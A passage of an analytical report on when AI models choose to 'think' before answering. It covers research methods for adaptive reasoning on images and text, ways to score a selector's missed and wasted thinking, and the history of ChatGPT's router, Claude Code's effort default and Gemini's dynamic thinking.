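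The share of questions that get thinking also depends heavily on the developers' settings. As they changed the feedback rules, the share on ChartQA ranged from 3% to 40%, while accuracy stayed between 88.1% and 89.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the model learns for itself when to think. Accuracy on ChartQA is so similar with and without thinking that almost any share gives about the same result.

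The model nearly matched R-4B's 56.8% on CharXiv's reasoning questions with an average of 72 tokens instead of 366. However, most of its improvement on those questions came from better direct answers. Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.5% before the training, and the new model scored 55.2% with thinking off. Letting the model choose when to think added another 1.5 points.

### L2T chooses how much to look

L2T has no setting to turn off thinking. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it to adjust how much of its reasoning is about the image and how long it reasons. Some earlier models inspect details by writing a program that crops or enlarges the image, then processing the result. L2T instead generates visual tokens among its words. Each token is one of 1,024 codes for image features, and the model learned to use them from examples in which they replaced the program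 and its output.

Part of the reward depends on the mix of visual and text tokens. The researchers used each training question's dataset, task category and keywords to label it as needing visual work, written reasoning, both or neither. How well the token mix matches this label counts for 10% of the reward, and correctness counts for 90%.

The other part concerns response length. The model answers each question 16 times. If at least 80% of the responses are correct, training favours the shorter correct ones. If fewer than 50% are correct, it gives extra credit to correct responses that are longer than the wrong ones. In between, length has no effect.

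L2T averaged 63.9% across eight benchmarks. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 57.9%, and a version trained with GRPO but without the adaptive rewards averaged 62.9%. DeepEyesV2, which writes and runs image-processing code, averaged 61.6%, and L2T processed questions 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast as DeepEyesV2 did.

Visual tokens made up 32% of the reasoning on perception tasks and 12% on reasoning tasks. This difference is partly a result of the labels, which came from task categories. The choice of tokens mainly saved computation. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward for the mix, average reasoning grew from 207 to 293 tokens on perception tasks and from 416 to 547 on reasoning tasks, but overall accuracy hardly changed (63.8%).

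With longer training and too many easy questions, L2T's reasoning can also collapse into a fixed template of about ten tokens. When this happened, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on perception tasks and 12.2 points on reasoning tasks, which fits the pattern in other tests.

Chen and colleagues also looked at individual test questions and found that L2T wrote the longest reasoning on those that both it and Qwen2.5-VL got wrong, and the shortest on those that both got right. But this grouping uses L2T's own answers, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning was useful, because a model confused by a problem will often write more and still fail.

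Chen and colleagues' analysis of 8,230 responses shows a weakness in using success rates to set reasoning length. Responses that failed because of a perception error averaged 242 tokens, compared with 277 for correct responses and 506 for those with faulty reasoning. They acknowledge that a low success rate may encourage longer reasoning on questions where it is unlikely to help.

*ThinkWise* offers a possible remedy. It rewards longer reasoning only when the model answered wrongly despite sufficient attention to the image, and the reward is larger for harder questions. If attention was weak, extra length is either not rewarded or penalized. But the method compares attention only among responses to the same question. If the model misses the same thin line in a chart every time, some of its responses will still count as attentive.

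### Checking the choice on each question

None of the four projects reports, for each test question, whether the model chose the better mode. *Think or Not?* (2025) made part of the necessary comparison by running a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B in both modes on AITZ, a set of phone-screen tasks. 52.1% of the answers were correct in both modes, and 14.5% were correct only without thinking. A model that always thinks would waste tokens on the first group and get the second group wrong.

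*Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into training across 11 multimodal tasks. For each question, the model produces several responses with thinking and several without, and the difference between the two success rates gives the benefit of thinking.

The method labels a question "must-think" if the benefit of thinking is large enough, and "safe-direct" if direct answers are reliable and thinking does worse by a set margin. It treats all other questions as uncertain and doesn't push the model toward either mode. To prevent the model from collapsing into one mode, a separate control lowers the reward for a mode that the model overuses while the other does better.

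These labels are closer to what a user needs than difficulty is, because they don't mark impossible questions as needing thought. But they do little to save tokens. If both modes always succeed, the question is labelled uncertain, so the label doesn't favor the answer that uses fewer tokens. The labels also exist only for training questions, so the model still has to predict whether thinking will help with a new image.

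*You Only Think Once* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining and reduces the guesswork by having the model answer directly before it decides whether to think. If the direct answer seems unsettled, the model thinks at most once. If that reasoning fails, the method falls back on a vote among direct answers. The drawback is that the model tries a direct answer first even when a question obviously needs thinking.

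### Kinds of task absent from training

R-4B offers some evidence that a learned choice about when to think can carry over to other tasks. Its reinforcement learning used only mathematics, but afterwards the model chose to think much more often on reasoning benchmarks and slightly more often on benchmarks such as OCRBench. However, an earlier training stage had covered charts, text recognition, captions and general knowledge, so these tasks weren't new to the model.

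The other tests of transfer have different gaps:

- AdaThinking-E's training sources include ChartQA and CharXiv, which also appear in its tests. OCR-Reasoning is not among the named sources, so its result there is better evidence.
- Omni-AutoThink's audio tests come from different datasets than its training questions, but they are still audio questions of a familiar kind.
- L2T averaged 13.5% on physics problems outside its training data, compared with 10.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Chen and colleagues don't report how long it reasoned or how many visual tokens it used there, so the result shows that its answers improved, not that its choices were good.

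None of the four projects separately reports how well its model chooses when to think on medical scans. That would be a useful test because Seed1.5-VL's use of thinking tokens poorly matched the benefit of thinking on radiology images.

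## How well do automatic choices work in products and in comparative tests?

Automatic thinking can score higher than keeping thinking always on or always off, but in published comparisons it falls well short of a perfect choice. Makers of commercial products explain how the choice works but don't report how often it is right. The most relevant outside test of commercial models on images measures a related decision, whether to use tools such as zoom.

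### Scoring a choice of mode

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs a model on 1,000 questions in both modes, enough times to know which mode gets each question right. An automatic selector then chooses a mode for each question.

| Which mode is right | Questions | How often the selector thinks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 550 | Doesn't affect the score | 550 |
| Only thinking | 130 | 100 times | 100 |
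| Only non-thinking | 50 | 15 times | 35 |
| Neither | 270 | Doesn't affect the score | 0 |

The selector gets 685 questions right. Always thinking would get 680 right, never thinking 600, and a perfect selector 730. Compared with a perfect selector, it loses 30 correct answers because it fails to think and 15 because it thinks when it shouldn't.

The score of 685 doesn't show how often the selector thinks on the other 820 questions, where the mode doesn't affect the result. It could think on none of them, for a total of 115 thinking responses, or on all of them, for a total of 935. Both versions would have the same accuracy, but the second would use far more compute.

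A tester can separate them by reporting two error rates:

Missed thinking = direct answers on questions that only thinking gets right ÷ all such questions

Wasted thinking = thinking on questions that a direct answer gets right ÷ all such questions

The selector fails to use thinking in 30 of the 130 cases that need it (23%). It uses thinking unnecessarily in 15 of 600 cases (2.5%) in the cheap version and 565 of 600 (94%) in the expensive one. Either rate alone is easy to game, because a model can avoid all misses by always thinking, or all wasted thinking by never thinking.

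Random choice is another baseline. A selector that thinks on a random share *s* of the questions would get 600 + 80*s* right on average. Matching the share for the version that thinks less often gives about 609, and for the one that thinks more often, about 675. Compared with these baselines, only the version that thinks less often shows much skill at choosing.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a single score for text models. One part has 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres are in a metre, and gives less credit for correct answers that use more thinking tokens. The other part has 610 hard problems and is scored only on accuracy. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low score on either part keeps it low.

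Across several Qwen3 models, always thinking scored an average of 24.3, and always answering directly scored 23.7. A router that sorted questions into simple and complex raised the score to 46.9. A perfect router, sending every simple question to direct answering and every complex one to thinking, would have scored 61.2.

On hard problems, the trained router kept most of the accuracy of constant thinking (41.7% compared with 45.9%). It did worse on easy problems, where it averaged 876 thinking tokens compared with 1,544 for constant thinking, so it probably sent about half of those problems to thinking mode.

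### Three strategies compared on text

HRBench, published by Ning and colleagues in May 2026, compares automatic strategies for choosing a mode on six models and five text benchmarks. At least two of the model families, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, accept images, but HRBench includes no image tests. The results show how the strategies can differ on text, but they may not carry over to photographs or charts.

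The simplest strategy is to let the model choose, within its own response, how much to reason. Qwen3.5 has a standing instruction to leave its reasoning block empty on simple problems, reason briefly on medium ones and thoroughly on complex ones.

The routing strategy first makes a separate call in which the same model, with thinking off, reads the problem and picks full thinking, no thinking, or a budget of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. If the software can't read the reply, it defaults to full thinking.

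In the remaining strategy, the model first gives a complete direct answer, and the software checks it for uncertainty, either by searching for 55 words and phrases or by measuring the model's next-token probabilities. If the answer is uncertain enough, the software discards it and starts again with thinking on, so the customer pays for both attempts.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B before any extra training. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, GPQA tests science, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test programming.

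| Strategy | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Mean accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 85.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 21.6% | 23.5% | 50.9% | 16,400 |
| Never think | 86.8% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 52.4% | 5,500 |
| Model chooses | 85.4% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 57.6% | 12,400 |
| Router chooses | 85.8% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 29.9% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 14,300 |
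| Think after uncertain words | 86.2% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 37.1% | 35.8% | 54.3% | 18,200 |
| Think after uncertain probabilities | 84.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 32.2% | 55.8% | 21,200 |

The mean accuracies here are averages of the five benchmark columns. Ning and colleagues print averages about 10 points lower in every row, such as 40.9% for constant thinking, although their token averages match the columns. The error doesn't change the ranking of the strategies for this model.

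All the automatic strategies had higher mean accuracy than both fixed modes. Letting the model choose whether to think worked best and used about a quarter fewer tokens than always thinking. Some of its gain may not come from choosing well, because the instruction also lets the model think briefly, which neither fixed mode allows.

A simpler rule would have done nearly as well. If a developer had used thinking for AIME and GPQA and turned it off for the other three benchmarks, mean accuracy would have been 56.0% with about 10,100 tokens. This would have beaten the router and both uncertainty checks with fewer tokens. The rule relies on knowing the results in advance, but a developer with a steady workload could find a similar one by testing a sample.

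#### Why did thinking lower the programming scores?

Constant thinking lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 9.3 on Codeforces. The output limit could explain much of this drop. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens, and with thinking on they averaged 16,100 on LiveCodeBench and 17,600 on Codeforces, so up to about half could have reached the limit before the model finished its program. Ning and colleagues don't report how many did.

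Their results for other methods support this explanation. A thinking budget of 16,384 tokens raised accuracy to 43.7% on LiveCodeBench and 35.2% on Codeforces, both higher than without thinking. Another method, which wrote a smaller budget into the prompt, reached 45.5% and 35.0% with fewer tokens than constant thinking. Evidently, thinking could help with these problems when the model stopped in time to write its answer.

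The 16,384-token budget raised average output on MATH500 from 9,100 to 16,300 tokens, so it must have lengthened other responses besides the longest ones. This makes the comparison imperfect, but the table still doesn't show that thinking makes the model worse at programming. Some of the automatic strategies' advantage over constant thinking may also come from fewer unfinished answers.

#### Where the strategies went wrong

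The router rated many problems as harder than the results justified. It sent about 60% of MATH500 problems to non-thinking mode but 93% of GPQA questions to thinking mode, where thinking raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Ning and colleagues point out that a router can't help on questions that neither mode gets right.

The check on probabilities triggered a second attempt on all 30 AIME problems. This was equivalent to constant thinking plus the extra computation for a discarded answer, so accuracy should have been about the same. It solved 19 problems and constant thinking solved 21, so differences of one or two problems on AIME mean little.

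The non-thinking mode in these tests averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME, so a strategy that picked it for a hard problem still got thousands of tokens of worked steps. Results could differ if the choice were between a short answer and long reasoning, which is probably what a product's users expect.

Reinforcement learning cut the router's average output from 14,300 to 5,000 tokens but raised its mean accuracy only from 54.0% to 54.6%. On AIME, the trained router averaged 7,100 tokens, fewer than either fixed mode. It can't have done that just by switching between the two modes, so it probably used its option to set a small budget.

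For the other five models, HRBench gives only averages, so readers can't check them against results on separate benchmarks. If the differences within that table are accurate, letting the model choose whether to think raised accuracy for Kimi-K2.5 by 6.9 points compared with always thinking, but lowered it for Seed-OSS-36B by 5.2 points and for gpt-oss-20B by 3.5. The two drops conflict with Ning and colleagues' claim that the strategy consistently improves accuracy while saving tokens.

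### Commercial models deciding when to look closer

*AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) scored the choices that models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made when answering questions about images. Each model could reason in text about the original picture, or first use tools to zoom in, rotate it or change its contrast. The models could reason in text either way, so the test measures the choice to use tools and does not directly measure the choice to turn thinking on or off.

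The researchers ran each model without tools on 1,300 questions about photographs, documents, screenshots, mathematics and general knowledge. They labelled tools as unnecessary for a model on each question it answered correctly, and as needed on the rest. They then let the model choose whether to use tools.

| Model | Needed and used | Needed, not used | Not needed, used | Not needed, not used | Selection score |
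|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 482 | 50 | 392 | 376 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 286 | 90 | 437 | 487 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 284 | 17 | 703 | 296 | 0.24 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 623 | 0 | 676 | 1 | 0.03 |

The selection score is the Matthews correlation coefficient. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* standing for the four counts in the order of the table:

Score = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

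A score of 1 means every choice matches the labels, and 0 means the choices are no better than chance. DeepEyesV2, a research model, used tools on every question that needed them, but it scored almost 0 because it also used them on all but one of the questions that didn't.

GPT-5 failed to use tools on 9% of the questions that needed them and used tools on 51% of those that didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 6% and 70%. Both commercial models mostly erred by using tools unnecessarily, which may be the better error for a user who cares about accuracy but not delay.

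A good selection score doesn't guarantee good answers. GPT-5 chose better than Gemini 3 Pro, but when the models chose for themselves, it got 78.7% of the questions right and Gemini got 86.3%. Zhang and colleagues also sorted GPT-5's mistakes by cause. About 8% came from using a tool when text reasoning would have worked, and another 7% disappeared when they forced the model to use a tool. Using tools badly, such as zooming into the wrong region, caused 42%.

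The invented example shows a weakness in the labels. A question that no method can answer is labeled as needing tools because the model failed without them, so the model gets credit for spending effort on it. Zhang and colleagues also altered some images and deliberately included many questions that a smaller model couldn't answer through text reasoning, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

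### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to decide which questions went to a reasoning model. The router failed almost immediately. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) gave the same explanation.

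Altman also promised to change how the router separated easy questions from hard ones, which suggests that OpenAI thought the router could be improved even when it was working. He gave no figures for how many requests the failure affected or how often the router chose wrongly.

*GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes widespread complaints, but these don't show how often the router was wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that some users also suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and ChatGPT began to show which model had written an answer when a user hovered over the regenerate button.

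OpenAI then gave the router another purpose. In September 2025, Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that routed individual sensitive and emotional messages to a reasoning model. Such a router may switch to thinking because of a question's subject, even if the question is easy, and a test that counted only correct answers would treat some of those switches as wasted.

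In December 2025, OpenAI stopped using its router to switch users of its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning automatically, according to a company note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users got the fast model by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on WIRED's reporting, gives the best available evidence of the router's effect. After the router was introduced, use of reasoning rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

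These figures show that the router made reasoning much more common, but not whether it picked the right questions to reason about. The increase coincided with a new model, so the router may not account for all of it. The rollback doesn't prove that the router chose badly, since more reasoning raises OpenAI's costs and makes users wait longer, and either could have been the reason for it.

For paying users, automatic switching became harder to find and then mostly disappeared. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a "Configure" menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. Later that year, according to the help page for GPT-5.5, the Instant setting could still switch itself to thinking. OpenAI warned there that ChatGPT might not show brief thinking, so users who chose Instant couldn't always tell which mode had answered.

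By late October 2026, users of paid plans chose a level of thinking with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The setting that lets Instant automatically think for longer remained available in the Business plan but not on the website for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI had gone from choosing for everyone to asking most paying users to choose. It hasn't published test results that would show whether the change improved answers.

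### Claude's adaptive thinking and a change of default

Claude decides whether to think without a separate router. A guide to Anthropic's models that AWS hosted in November 2026 still stated that Claude always thinks at high effort and above. In the test with 18 dilemmas, however, Claude Opus 5 usually didn't think even at its highest effort level.

That result contradicts the guide, but the test didn't measure whether thinking would have improved the direct answers, so it isn't evidence of poor fit. The guide warns developers that quality may drop on tasks that benefit from reasoning if they instruct the model to think less often. It tells them to measure the effect on their own work but doesn't say how large it tends to be.

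The best-documented case of a maker choosing wrongly for its users involves the default effort setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the tool with effort set to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March, the company lowered the default to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks.

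Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort menu, but most users kept the medium default. On 7 April, the company restored high effort as the default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Claude Code users could adjust effort manually, but Pro subscribers couldn't change the default effort level in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, another Anthropic product.

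The complaints can't show how much harm the lower default did, because other faults overlapped with it. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some conversations, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep responses short, and removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Worse answers in early April could have come from the default, the bug or both.

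Anthropic had trouble telling them apart too. Its internal use and evaluations didn't reproduce the reported problems at first, and the tests it ran before adding the instruction had found no decline. A company that relies on similar tests to set its automatic thinking could also miss a loss of quality. These changes affected programming work in Anthropic's own products but not its API, so they are weak evidence about Claude's choices on images.

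### Gemini's dynamic thinking

Google's examples of easy, medium and hard tasks for Gemini's dynamic thinking are all text, so developers can learn little from them about how the model assesses the difficulty of a task that includes an image.

The radiology study by Hong and colleagues offers a limited check on automatic choices. Gemini-2.5-Flash used about twice as many thinking tokens on open questions as on yes-or-no questions, even though thinking raised its score only on the yes-or-no questions. The score differences are small, but they don't suggest that the model thought more on the type of question where thinking helped more.

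Automatic choices are harder to check in newer models. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have no off setting for thinking, so nobody outside the companies can find out which questions they would have answered correctly without it. Testers can turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5 but can't make it think on every request. Comparing effort levels in these models shows whether more effort helps on average, but shows little about the model's choices on individual questions.

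### Who should choose?

The main argument for letting the model choose is that it can adjust its thinking to each request. Someone who asks what Central sold in 2025 and then which shop grew fastest would otherwise have to change the setting between two messages about the same chart. Many people would never change it. Under 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using reasoning before the router was introduced, and most Claude Code users kept whichever default Anthropic set.

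Even when a model has access to the request, it may not predict well whether thinking will help, because it can react to superficial features. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant answer options to easy multiple-choice questions, thinking grew by about 42 tokens per option. Questions with numerical answers also led to much more thinking, even when they asked for a simple fact, and in four of the five models the extra thinking didn't improve accuracy. A table full of numbers might have the same effect on a multimodal model, although nobody has tested that here.

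R-4B and similar research models suggest that training can teach models better cues for when to think, but it can't guarantee that the maker's goals match the user's. Anthropic lowered its default thinking setting partly to reduce delays and make usage limits last longer, and a maker can just as easily use a router to save itself money. A user who gets a weak answer may have no way to tell that the system skipped thinking.

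A developer has other reasons to want a firm control. Suppose a company processes 100,000 receipts a day, and thinking adds 300 tokens to a request. If the model thinks about 10% of the receipts, the company pays for 3 million extra tokens a day. If a new version thinks about 60%, the company pays for 18 million, although its software hasn't changed. Because any request might involve thinking, the company also has to plan for the slowest response. And if an auditor submits the same receipt twice, the model could think about it once and answer directly the other time.

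Using a fixed setting instead of an automatic one solves only part of the problem. Turning thinking on for every request doesn't control how long the model thinks, and costs varied widely in Moon's test even at a constant effort level. It may not make answers more repeatable, since it made Gemini-2.5-Flash less consistent on radiology questions. Turning thinking off gives better control of cost and delay, as long as the model doesn't reason at length in its visible answer.

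Turning thinking off can also lower accuracy. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, a model that never thinks gets 85 fewer right than one with the imperfect selector. A model that always thinks gets only 5 fewer right, so a developer who can afford the tokens might reasonably accept that loss for a simpler system.

The value of automatic thinking depends largely on how varied the requests are. The receipt company sends the same kind of image all day, so it can test a few hundred receipts in both modes and keep the better setting. HRBench supports this approach, since a fixed mode for each benchmark would have beaten a router that judged every problem separately. A general chatbot receives birthday photographs, tax forms and geometry problems from people who mostly don't know that a thinking setting exists. Automatic thinking makes more sense there, if users can see when the model has thought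 and can ask it to think again.

Even when a user picks a thinking level by hand, ChatGPT may continue with another model once the user reaches a limit on thinking. The choice of levels also depends on the plan, since OpenAI offers Extra High thinking on Pro, Business and Enterprise but not on Plus.
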